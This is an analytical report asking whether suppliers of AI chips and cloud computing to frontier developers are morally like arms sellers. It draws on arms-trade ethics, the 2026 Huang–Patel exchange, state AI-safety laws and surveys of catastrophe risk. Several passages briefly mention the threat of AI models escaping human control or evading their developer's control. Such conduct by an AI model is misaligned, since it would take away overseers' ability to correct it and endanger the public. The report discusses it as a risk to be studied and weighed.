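# Are suppliers to frontier AI like arms sellers? Judging sales to a customer whose risky activity is mostly beneficial

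## The comparison between AI suppliers and arms sellers

The companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which most of these companies buy or rent from other firms. Some critics have likened selling this computing power to selling arms, because they think whoever equips a dangerous customer is partly responsible for what the customer does. The comparison is far from exact, since the same chips are used for video games and molecular simulations, and building advanced AI is a lawful business whose products many people find useful. Yet some of the people building it warn that it could lead to catastrophe. Whether a supplier to such a customer deserves the blame people direct at arms sellers, a milder kind, or none depends on the goods, the customer and the risk.

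### Who sells what to whom

The chain begins with a chip designer, such as the American market leader, Nvidia. In *Jensen Huang*, an April 2026 interview with Nvidia's chief executive, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described how Nvidia sends a design file to TSMC, a manufacturer in Taiwan. TSMC builds the processors and packages them with memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and another Taiwanese firm assembles the racks. Cloud providers such as Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller CoreWeave buy racks and rent out the computing time. OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors use that time to train models and run them for users, the people and businesses that pay for a chatbot or a coding assistant.

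"Developer" here means a company that trains a frontier model (defined below), and "supplier" means a company that sells or rents the developer chips or cloud computing. Some firms are both. Google designs its own AI chip, the TPU, trains its Gemini models on it, and provides it to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Patel reckoned that two of the three best models in the world at the time, Claude and Gemini, were trained on TPUs, while Huang maintained that OpenAI still relied overwhelmingly on Nvidia. The moral question therefore applies to suppliers in general, though most of the public argument has been about Nvidia.

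A chip designer often sells to a cloud company, which then rents the chips to the developer that trains the AI. Patel said that five large cloud companies bring in about 60 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, and Huang answered that most of those chips serve the clouds' outside customers. Nvidia still knows something about what those developers are doing. Huang called the number of Nvidia engineers assigned to AI labs "insane", and said that their help often makes a lab's software run twice as fast. Nvidia has also invested in OpenAI and Anthropic.

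### Dual use, twice over

Training a model means running huge quantities of data through it while a program repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its outputs. *Frontier training* is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which takes very large amounts of computing power. A frontier model can write software, summarise case law and answer questions about chemistry, and its developer cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. A hospital's program for reading scans, by contrast, does one job and takes a tiny fraction of the computing power to train.

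A good or activity is *dual use* if it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Export-control law uses the phrase more narrowly, for goods with both civilian and military applications. This report uses the broad sense because a catastrophe could happen without military involvement.

A film studio could use a single rack of Nvidia processors in a rented data centre to generate images, and a drug company could use it to search for new compounds. Huang mentioned Lilly, which can run its own supercomputer for this, and he also listed fluid dynamics, particle physics and the search for energy deposits as uses. A developer could instead rent the rack, along with thousands of others, for frontier training. At this outer layer, nearly everything a customer might do with the rack is harmless.

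It is harder to say how much of the trade goes to each use. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion, of which $89.0 billion came from data centres. Gaming and everything else therefore made up less than 8 per cent, so a defence of the chip trade that points to video games covers only a small part of it. Patel made a similar point when he told Huang that Nvidia did not earn its $60 billion a quarter from pharmaceuticals and quantum research. The data-centre figure also includes scientific computing, smaller models and the running of finished models for users, so it gives only a high upper limit on frontier training's share.

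Suppose the rack does go to frontier training. A few days before Patel's interview came out, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that, by the company's account, had found thousands of serious security flaws across every major operating system and browser. One had been in OpenBSD, a system designed with security as its first concern, for 27 years. People can use this skill to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave other companies access first so they could patch their products.

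The inner layer extends well past software. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on the risks of powerful AI. He expects machines with outputs "ranging from words or videos to biological agents or weapons systems", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Quartz reports that he also expects the same systems to bring extraordinary gains in science and medicine. Some researchers also fear harm that no user intends, because people might lose control of a model altogether. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making models act as their makers intend), put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 per cent. Huang puts the chance at zero, at least for the years to 2030, according to *Huang said pace yourselves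 in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026). The two men were speaking of different periods, but a few extra years do not explain so large a gap.

In this arrangement, called *nested dual use*, a dual-use good is sold for an activity that is itself both beneficial and dangerous. At the outer layer, where the supplier chooses its customers, it can in principle serve the drug company and turn away another customer. At the inner layer, the customer's own activity, it can't separate the benefit from the danger, because one training run produces a skill at finding flaws that serves both engineers and intruders. Selling the developer fewer chips reduces both. The developer keeps some control over who may use the finished model, as Anthropic showed with Mythos, but by then the supplier has already delivered the goods.

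### The dispute of 2026

The weapons comparison reached a wide audience in January 2026, when Amodei objected to chip sales to China in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. A few weeks earlier, President Trump had cleared Nvidia to sell Chinese customers the H200, a powerful chip though no longer its best, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) quotes him as saying of the sales, "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." eWeek's *Davos 2026* gives the rest of the sentence, in which the seller brags that Boeing made the casings.

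Amodei's remark about the casings was aimed at the defence that chip exports to China spread American influence, which he doubted. According to Digital Watch's *Amodei warns US AI chip exports to China risk national security*, he worried that AI might soon concentrate unprecedented intelligence in data centres controlled by individual states. He was therefore objecting to the buyer. If chips were like weapons no matter who held them, the comparison would also apply to Anthropic, which acquires vast amounts of AI computing for frontier training. Amodei also had a commercial interest, since Chinese developers compete with his company, though this does not make his argument wrong.

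In April, Patel put the Boeing remark to Huang, who replied, "Comparing AI to anything that you just mentioned is lunacy." Patel, who said he was playing devil's advocate, then proposed a comparison with enriched uranium, which has good and bad uses and which the United States still does not want to send to other countries. Huang called the analogy "lousy" and "illogical" but did not say why at that point. Uranium is the better parallel, because like a chip it is an input and has a peaceful use. But the parallel is incomplete, because fuelling a reactor and building a bomb are different projects, whereas a single training run can produce both useful and dangerous skills.

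Huang gave two reasons later in the conversation, after Patel restated his case without mentioning uranium. Patel argued that any additional computing power helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of it, and that such models can attack software. So although a chip may not be a nuclear weapon, he said, it "enables a weapon of a kind". Huang replied that the same argument would apply to ordinary processors and memory chips, and added, "You might as well say it to electricity."

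This reduction to absurdity succeeds against anyone who thinks supplying a necessary input is enough for blame. Frontier training needs electricity as much as it needs chips, and hardly anyone regards a power company as an arms seller. But a critic can grant that and still point to differences of degree: what share of the good goes to the dangerous use, how hard it would be for the buyer to get the good elsewhere, and how much the seller knows. A power station serves a whole region, while a contract to provide one developer with several gigawatts of AI computing, such as the deal between Anthropic, Google and the chip company Broadcom that Patel mentioned, serves one customer with a well-known line of work. Patel answered that Washington already restricts exports of the technology for making the most advanced memory, so governments do distinguish among general-purpose inputs. Huang said that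 Nvidia's industry sells plenty of memory and processors to China, and that he thought this right.

Huang gave his other reason when Patel returned to uranium: "It's a chip that they can make themselves." If the buyer would get the same thing from someone else, refusing to sell protects nobody. Patel asked why Chinese companies then wanted Nvidia's chips so badly, and Huang said that Nvidia's were better. He saw no contradiction, because buyers without a better choice take the one they have. But the more his chips outperform the substitute, the more difference his sales make. Patel said the leading Huawei chip reached between a third and a half of the H200's level on the main measures, and Huang replied that the Chinese simply use twice as many. They did not settle how many chips Huawei could produce.

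The whole exchange concerned sales to a rival state. The fear was that a foreign government, or companies under its influence, would use a model against Americans, and it is easy to talk of weapons when the feared harm is an attack. A domestic developer that trains a model lawfully and sells it to the public is a different sort of buyer, and such developers buy far more of the goods. Croucher cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and roughly 10 per cent in China. If frontier training carries a risk of catastrophe wherever it happens, most of the supplier's contribution to that risk comes from sales that no export rule forbids.

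Public argument has been slow to move beyond chips reaching China. At a Senate hearing on that subject on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren charged that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang had spent years raising his company's profits by putting national security at risk (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang replied in writing that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). That reply is relevant to smuggling, but it gives no guidance on a sale that the law allows without conditions.

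On the domestic side, Huang also places the duty on the developer. He said in September that labs should not ship models they cannot control, and he supported outside auditors (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). That rule applies once a model exists, so it leaves open whether anyone should reconsider training it. The same month, Amodei urged the industry to slow its gains in capability so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed the same day, according to Croucher. The leaders of two of the largest customers for AI computing had thus said publicly, to their suppliers as well as everyone else, that the work was moving too fast.

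In June, Huang said of export controls that "you have to be very specific about the risk that you're concerned about" (Fortune, 2026). This is a reasonable demand, and it applies equally to moral criticism of suppliers. Calling a supplier an "arms seller" is an accusation, and to assess it we need to know what the arms seller did wrong and whether the AI supplier does that too.

### The argument in premises

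The most natural defence of the supplier goes like this:

1. People blame arms sellers because their customers' core activity is violence.
2. Frontier training is not violence.
3. So the blame does not carry over to those who supply frontier training.

A customer's "core activity" is what it buys the goods to do. An army buys shells to fire them at people, or to threaten to. A developer buys computing power to make a product, and any catastrophe that followed would be a side effect the developer had hoped to avoid.

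Premise 1 is a claim about the ethics of the arms trade, which we test next by looking at what arms buyers do with weapons. They never fire much of what they buy, and they fire some of the rest in self-defence, so violence alone may not explain why arms sellers are blamed. Premise 2 looks true by definition, but it relies on describing the customer's activity as lawful and largely beneficial, though also dangerous. We check that description after the claim about arms.

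The two premises support the conclusion only if a customer's violence is the only thing that could make a supplier blameworthy to a similar degree. Many people would blame a barman who pours another whisky for a man holding his car keys, even though driving is not violence, the man only wants to get home, and most such journeys end safely. Testing the assumption requires calculating the expected harm and benefit through both layers of use, deciding whether the developer wrongs the people it puts at risk, and deciding whether the supplier shares in that wrong. If the assumption is false, firms that sell to blasting contractors, nuclear plants or pathogen laboratories may be a better model for the supplier's responsibility than arms sellers. What a supplier ought to check before it sells, and when the defence no longer holds, depends on which of these it most resembles.

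## What arms buyers do with weapons

*Trends in International Arms Transfers, 2025* (George, Djokic and colleagues, 2026) presents the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's figures on deliveries of major weapons, such as aircraft, warships, tanks and missiles. Japan imported 76 per cent more of these weapons in 2021–25 than in the previous five years, but did not use them to fight anyone. Ukraine imported more than any other country and used its weapons for a good reason, to defend itself against an invading army. Few people would think worse of a company for selling to either country, which counts against the premise that people blame arms sellers because their customers' core activity is violence.

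### Why states may buy weapons

In *Weapons, Security, & Oppression* (2015), the political philosopher James Christensen argues that an arms trade can be morally defensible. He begins with a right to physical safety, including rights not to be assaulted, tortured or killed. On his account, this right gives people's state a duty to protect them, which it cannot do without weapons because criminals, terrorists and hostile neighbours are armed. Some states can't make enough good weapons themselves, so they must import them, and someone must be free to sell to them.

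Christensen argues that states cannot protect people by abolishing weapons everywhere, because no state has the power to do so. Even if every government agreed to disarm, some might hide their arsenals or rearm later, leaving the honest ones defenceless.

Much of the trade is between rich countries that could make their own weapons. Christensen thinks this is acceptable too, because if a state may make weapons for a legitimate purpose, it may also buy them from someone who makes them more cheaply. Congress reasoned similarly in the Arms Export Control Act (as published by Justia), which says that the rising cost and complexity of defence equipment make it uneconomic for any country to meet all its legitimate defence needs from its own factories.

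Christensen is also not much troubled that arms firms profit from other people's aggression. Locksmiths and insurers profit from burglary, and nobody wants to close them down.

He then uses the same right to safety to set two limits, one of which is on the kinds of weapons that may be sold. Nerve gas can drift and kill people far from the battlefield, and land mines go on maiming people long after a war ends. Such weapons endanger too many people who have done nothing to make themselves legitimate targets. Christensen argues that if it is wrong for anyone to use a weapon, it is also wrong to sell it. Nuclear weapons complicate this, because threatening to use them may make their use less likely. He tentatively suggests that a seller would have to be reasonably sure the buyer would never use them.

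The other limit, Christensen holds, is that states must not arm governments that kill and torture their own citizens or attack other countries. Weapons give such a government the tools for abuse and strengthen it against internal opponents and outsiders who might intervene. By selling them, a state also signals that foreign cooperation will continue however the government behaves.

After the attacks of September 2001, the United States sold more weapons to several such governments, including Uzbekistan's, because they were helping it fight terrorism. Christensen doubts that this made Americans safer, but his main objection is that a state's duty to protect its citizens extends only to permissible means. Someone late for a friend's wedding may not run red lights. A driver with a dying passenger may take more risks than usual, but a mother may not kill a stranger to get a heart for her dying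 child.

Christensen later softened the second limit. In *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), he points out that "outlaw states", his term for oppressive or aggressive regimes, can themselves be victims of aggression. A dictator who repels an invader mainly wants to stay in power, but his subjects may still be better off than they would be under the invader. Christensen's short article for The Conversation, *Can selling weapons to oppressive and violent states ever be justified*, gives the example of American shipments to the Soviet Union during the Second World War, which helped the Red Army resist the Nazis. He thinks such cases are rare. Even then the seller has to compare arms with other kinds of help, since a regime can turn its weapons on its own people, pass them on or lose them to looters.

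### The same weapon defends and attacks

Weapons are therefore dual use at the inner layer, where the customer can use armed force to protect people or oppress them, often with identical equipment. In 2025 India and Pakistan fought briefly, as did Cambodia and Thailand. George and colleagues note that all four used imported arms, and these worked the same way whichever side was in the right. The outer layer is wide for chips, which can also be used for work such as rendering films, but it hardly exists for weapons, because customers almost always buy them for armed force.

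The philosopher John Forge argues in *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* that there are no defensive weapons. If he is right, a seller can't avoid aiding aggression by selling only weapons meant for defense. A missile shield can stop a surprise attack, but it can also protect a country that has just launched one, by destroying the few missiles its victim has left to fire back. A weapon's purpose can also change after delivery. The United States kept cruise missiles in the Cold War to deter an attack on its allies, then rearmed them and fired them in the Gulf Wars. Forge adds elsewhere that nobody can infer a state's aggressive intent from the weapons it holds. A seller who wants to know what a buyer will do therefore has to look at how the buyer has behaved, more than at what it orders.

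Forge draws a much harsher conclusion than Christensen. He thinks nobody should knowingly equip others to do harm without a justification for the harm itself. A weapons designer can't be sure of having one, he thinks, because a design may last for decades after the emergency that prompted it. He would allow weapons research only under an immediate threat of attack. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge, 2021), he rejects weapons research altogether, while Jai Galliott objects that a blanket ban on AI in weapons is too crude.

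Forge's argument is more persuasive about designers than about sellers. Anyone with the right workshop can copy a rifle's blueprint, whereas a seller delivers a specific number of aircraft to a specific government, whose record is usually public. But the seller still loses control of the aircraft at delivery. Christensen points out that a state that sends jets to help rebels can recall the jets if the rebels start killing civilians, but it cannot take back guns it has given them. A company that sells chips outright has much the same problem. A cloud provider is closer to the state that sends jets, since it can stop serving a customer whose conduct changes.

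### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Even if weapons have good uses as well as bad ones, arms sellers still differ from AI suppliers in one way. As Christensen notes, people buy weapons because weapons can injure. This is true even of the best buyers. Ukraine stops an invading column by destroying it, and Japan deters an attack by making potential attackers afraid of what would follow. Neither would have any use for a shell that could not hurt anyone, whereas a chip that could never contribute to a catastrophe would still meet an AI developer's needs.

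Even a purely deterrent force works by threatening harm, but an AI model can be useful without anyone being attacked or frightened. This is true even though its developer may want it to have abilities that someone could use for harm, such as Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding security flaws.

According to the doctrine of double effect, it can be permissible to cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates this with two bomber pilots. One kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the other bombs a military target, knowing that just as many civilians nearby will die. Many people think only the second pilot may go ahead, provided the target is important enough.

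A catastrophe from frontier training would be a side effect on any reading of the doctrine, because it would not help the developer make its product. Military self-defence is harder to classify. Thomas Aquinas, usually credited with the doctrine, held that a person who kills an attacker intends only to save his own life, so the attacker's death is also a side effect. If he is right, the contrast between soldiers and developers is smaller than it looks. But a soldier who fires an artillery shell at a tank crew at least intends to put the crew out of action, and it is hard to describe that as a side effect.

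The distinction between intended harms and side effects gives the AI supplier only a limited defense, because a harm isn't excused by being unintended. The good must be large enough to justify the harm, and the person causing it should look for less harmful ways to get the same good. A doctor may not treat kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain. Intended harm can also be permissible, as it often is when someone injures an attacker. Some philosophers deny that intentions affect whether an act is permissible at all, though they agree that intentions can reveal a fault in how someone made a decision.

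The distinction between intending harm and merely foreseeing it can be applied to customers as well as sellers. Christensen observes in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* (2020) that many arms exporters seem merely to foresee the harm their weapons do. Suppose rebels blew up a shipment just after delivery. The exporter would still have achieved its aim of making money. By this test most arms sellers intend no more harm than Nvidia does, yet people blame some of them severely. An AI supplier therefore can't escape blame simply by pointing out that it never wanted a catastrophe.

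### Which arms sale the critics mean

This section separates three kinds of arms sale. The first is to a democracy under attack, and Ukraine is the clearest example. George and colleagues report that Ukraine's share of world imports of major arms rose from 0.1 per cent in 2016–20 to 9.7 per cent in 2021–25, and that at least 36 states have supplied it since the full-scale invasion in 2022. Ukraine's weapons kill people every day, and the case for selling them rests on its right to defend itself.

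Other buyers hope never to use their weapons. Poland's arms imports rose more than ninefold between the same two periods, as fear of Russia and doubts about American protection pushed up demand across Europe. If deterrence works, Poland gets what it paid for without fighting. The purchase has risks, since Poland's neighbours might arm in response, but the customer's core activity is keeping the peace.

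The third kind of buyer uses weapons on people it should be protecting. In September 2014 the Hong Kong police fired tear gas at peaceful pro-democracy protesters. A British company had supplied the gas with the British government's approval. According to Christensen, Britain then issued a licence in 2015 for unlimited sales of tear gas and other crowd-control equipment to Hong Kong. During the much larger protests of 2019, the authorities fired thousands of rounds of tear gas and hundreds of rubber bullets. Britain stopped issuing new licences that June but left the existing ones in force. Christensen admits that Hong Kong was a less obvious outlaw than apartheid South Africa, but he worries about any government that a seller can reasonably expect to use the goods for repression.

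Some arms buyers are neither purely defensive nor purely aggressive. The United Arab Emirates imports air-defence missiles, which most people would call protective, but critics in the supplier countries question its part in the conflicts in Sudan and Yemen. The law doesn't clearly separate these purposes either. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* explains that the United States may sell arms only for certain uses, including legitimate self-defence and "internal security". A government that shoots demonstrators would probably describe that as internal security.

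These cases undermine the first premise because they show that a customer's violence doesn't explain why people blame the seller. Ukraine's suppliers arm a very violent campaign and receive little blame. People blame a seller when the customer uses the weapons to wrong someone and the seller could have foreseen it. So a supplier to a frontier AI developer can't clear itself just by pointing out that training isn't violence. It would also have to show that the developer wrongs nobody.

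Critics of chip sales to China nearly always have in mind the third kind of buyer or a foreign aggressor. Amodei's remark about nuclear weapons and North Korea describes a case that breaks both of Christensen's limits, since nobody should use the weapon or arm the regime. Senator Jim Banks, who introduced a bill to restrict chip exports, said that in a war "you don't give your enemy your best weapons and technologies", according to a June 2026 article on his office's website.

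Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, makes the comparison more carefully. His bill would have Congress review sales of advanced chips to adversaries "just as it does with arms sales", according to the committee's *Chairman Mast Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act to Secure America's Technological Dominance*. He also wants to speed up exports of American AI to allies. This treats chips as governments already treat fighter jets, which they sell to allies and withhold from adversaries. On that view, an American AI developer is as acceptable a buyer of chips as an ally like Japan is of jets.

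For a critic who objects to frontier training itself, whoever does it, Christensen's limit on indiscriminate weapons is a better comparison, because it applies regardless of the buyer and is based on harm that spreads to people who are not legitimate targets. A model that had escaped human control might do such harm, but only if something had gone badly wrong, whereas nerve gas does it whenever it works as intended. The critic must therefore argue from the probability of disaster, which an objection to nerve gas does not require.

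For nuclear sales, Christensen suggests the condition that the seller be reasonably sure the worst will not happen. This condition looks more promising, but AI suppliers would find it harder to meet in one respect, because a developer that loses control of a model can no longer choose to hold it back, as a government can with a bomb.

### "Someone else would sell anyway"

When reporters asked about the tear gas in Hong Kong, the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said the police could have bought it from the United States. Christensen calls this the *inconsequence argument*: the sale was permissible because it left the victims no worse off than they would have been without it. Politicians had used the same defence for selling arms to apartheid South Africa. Huang's remark that China can make its own chips is a variant in which the buyer would supply itself.

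The argument depends on facts that sellers rarely establish. An extra seller can push prices down, so the regime gets more weapons for its money. One seller's weapons may be better than the alternatives. And a country that sells has no chance of persuading others to refuse. Christensen concedes that competition also reduces what oppressive states earn from their own arms exports, which weakens the point about prices. Still, to rely on the argument, a seller would have to know how much its rivals could deliver, when and at what price. Britain issued a licence with no limit on quantity, so it could not claim to know that its sales made no difference.

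These replies apply to chips with little change. Huang himself said that Nvidia's products were better than the Chinese ones. The buyer's behaviour can also change. Lawfare reports that China has both approved and restricted imports of the chips Washington is arguing over. For an American developer, the substitute would usually be another supplier, such as Google in place of Nvidia, so the effect of a refusal would depend on whether that supplier has chips to spare.

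Christensen thinks a sale can hurt people even if it makes no material difference. He distinguishes a conditional exporter, who sells to an outlaw state only if the sale is unlikely to make things worse, from an unconditional one, who would sell regardless. People living under the regime can't tell the two apart. They see a foreign company selling their rulers the means to abuse them, and they reasonably conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them. He calls the resulting distress *expressed harm*.

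An arms sale can send an insulting message even if the exporter means no insult. Christensen, in *Selling Weapons to Oppressive Regimes*, compares the exporter to an employer who turns down an applicant because someone else is better qualified, but behaves in a way that makes the applicant reasonably suspect racism.

The inconsequence argument doesn't apply to expressed harm, because insults accumulate. Only one country can sell a regime a given batch of tear gas, but Britain and the United States can both offer it, and both can invite the regime's officials to an arms fair, as Britain has done with Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. Each offer is a further insult, on top of any material harm the regime does with the weapons it buys. Christensen imagines that an exporter could prove its good faith by giving a large share of the proceeds to the victims. Britain, for example, could have donated its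 tear-gas earnings to Hong Kong's democracy movement.

He doesn't claim that expressed harm always settles the question, and it probably doesn't. Someone choking on tear gas is likely to care more about the gas than about the foreign supplier's attitude. His reply shows that a sale can do some harm even when it changes nothing else, but that harm may be small.

Some chip sales could do expressed harm. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast HFAC Advances AI OVERWATCH Act* lists surveillance among the uses of advanced chips, and a dissident whose government used American processors to track her might well resent the company that sold them. But the more harmless uses a product has, the less reason anyone has to read contempt into its sale. A foreign data centre may use processors for banking, so selling them would express contempt less clearly than selling tear gas to police, who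 have few innocent uses for it.

It is less obvious whom a supplier insults by selling to a frontier developer at home. A catastrophe would kill the supplier's staff and shareholders along with everyone else, so the supplier isn't treating any particular group as unimportant. A person who accepts Hubinger's estimate of the danger could still feel dismissed when Huang, whose company earns billions from the work, puts the chance of catastrophe at zero. Huang may sincerely believe his figure, but on Christensen's account it would still be an insult if people had good reason to take it as indifference.

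An AI supplier that relies on the inconsequence argument, claiming that its sales make no difference to the risk, cannot also take credit for the benefits. Christensen assumes, for simplicity, that the arms sales he discusses bring no benefits beyond those that would have come anyway. An AI supplier will want to reject that assumption and point to new medicines and better software. But if another company would have sold the developer the same chips, those benefits would have arrived without this supplier too.

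## Checking whether frontier training is lawful, beneficial and dangerous

A supplier that takes credit for new medicines and better software assumes that its customer, the developer, runs a lawful and largely beneficial business that carries a risk of catastrophe as a side effect. The supplier could be wrong about any of the three: the law, the benefit or the danger.

### What the law permits

Developers need no licence to begin a training run in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, but state law does impose duties on them. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who has trained or started to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. If such a developer earns over $500 million a year, it must publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must summarise its risk assessments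 whenever it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses only in-house. It must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger.

The act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least a billion dollars of damage. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's control. This threshold is far lower than mass death or the permanent loss of human control, so a developer can accept the legal duty without conceding that its work threatens humanity. But the definition covers risks from developing a model as well as from releasing it. The legislators also recorded their hopes that AI would help medicine, wildfire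 forecasting and climate science, so they, like the supplier's defenders, saw frontier training as both beneficial and dangerous.

New York followed in March 2026, when its governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act. From January 2027, developers must file disclosures, publish detailed risk documents and report safety incidents (Davis Polk, 2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can add further rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring an annual independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits do not start until 2028, and they test whether the developer complies with the act, so a developer could pass one while running a risk that most people would think far too high.

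Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the three state laws as a national standard in practice, because developers operate nationwide. The European Union's AI Act has a similar structure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company offering such a model in Europe must evaluate it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, and in serious cases it can have a model withdrawn from the market.

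The US government has also restricted the use of finished models. On 12 June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The order limited who could use the models, but Anthropic remained free to train their successors.

So the legal claim is true, but it doesn't show that frontier training is morally acceptable. The British company whose tear gas reached Hong Kong's police also had its government's approval. Lawmakers also tend to act late. Oil companies lawfully sold leaded petrol for decades while it damaged children's brains. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the existing advance regulation of frontier models "anemic". He wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to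 have the power to check that developers are properly investigating and reducing the risks, which goes further than requiring developers to publish a plan.

A supplier has more reason for confidence when a legislature has examined an activity and allowed it on conditions than when it has not addressed the activity. But the legislators who have regulated frontier AI mostly asked developers to describe and manage the risk, without deciding how much risk was acceptable. They also represent only a fraction of the people whom a catastrophe would kill.

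### Benefits so far, and benefits to come

Many of AI's best-known successes don't depend on frontier training, so they aren't evidence of its benefits. If all frontier training stopped, hospitals could keep improving the software that reads mammograms. The supplier's defence therefore has to rest on what general-purpose models do.

Some of that is well measured. *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, studied 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gradually introduced an assistant built on a general-purpose language model. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour, and the least experienced gained the most.

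Researchers from OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, compared staff with and without an assistant built on GPT-4o over 39,849 patient visits. They reported in 2025 that the assisted staff made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors. They could not show that patients recovered better, and OpenAI was studying its own product.

The results for programmers are more mixed. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a trial in early 2025 in which 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when METR let them use AI, though they thought it had sped them up. In a follow-up that METR described in early 2026, programmers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. METR had trouble running the comparison because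 many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Another way to measure the benefit is to ask what people would have to be paid to give AI up. Brynjolfsson and Avinash Collis asked Americans this and got an average of $98 a month, from which they estimated a total benefit to American users of $97 billion in 2024. Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* expected an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, for adults who use chatbots in 2026, with a minority of heavy users pulling up the average. Experiments in 2019 valued email at $8,414 a year and search engines at $17,530, though differences in method make the comparison rough.

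All these benefits come from existing models. The customer-support assistant ran on a relative of GPT-3, and GPT-4o was over a year old when the Nairobi results appeared. If every developer stopped training tomorrow, the clinics could keep using their assistant, though they would still need chips to run it. Selling chips to run existing models is therefore much easier to defend than selling them for further training, which has to be justified by what the next model will add.

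Past experience gives some reason to expect a lot from frontier training. Ramakrishnan cites Stanford's AI Index for 2026, which reports that the best models went from 60 per cent to nearly 100 per cent of the human baseline on a well-known set of programming problems in one year. But as METR's programmers discovered, a gain in ability does not translate directly into benefit.

The most useful forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, who considered a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 in the slow scenario and 500,000 in the rapid one, and American life expectancy in 2100 to be 85 years in the slow scenario and 95 in the rapid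 one. If the panel is right, slowing AI development would also do great harm.

Many of the forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for the deaths, and did not expect new treatments discovered by AI to make much difference soon. The forecasters also predicted that life satisfaction would stay roughly flat in either world. Because there is still progress in the slow world, the gap between the two forecasts measures the value of going faster, not the value of any one training run, and even less the value of one supplier's chips.

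### Estimates of catastrophe

The best-known survey of AI researchers is now three years old. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean 16.2 per cent. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from zero to 70 per cent.

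Critics have suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Only 15 per cent of the people contacted took part, but AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by the survey's organiser, gives good reasons to doubt that this explains the result. The invitation did not mention risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had the same median as everyone else, 5 per cent. This last finding is evidence against a skewed sample, but it also suggests that the estimate may not reflect much analysis.

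A self-selected audience can give very different results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a poll at Harvard that used nearly the same question. The median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent. Kauk put the question to 241 language models, and their median was 10 per cent. He warns that their answers probably reflect what people have written, including earlier surveys, which is a reason not to count the models as 241 more experts.

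The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent figures, from May and June 2026. Its panel considered a narrower outcome, in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2030 at 0.08 per cent in the slow-progress scenario and 1 per cent in the rapid one. For 2100, the estimates were 2 and 10 per cent. The forecasters thought fast progress was more dangerous partly because it leaves governments less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before such a large one could happen.

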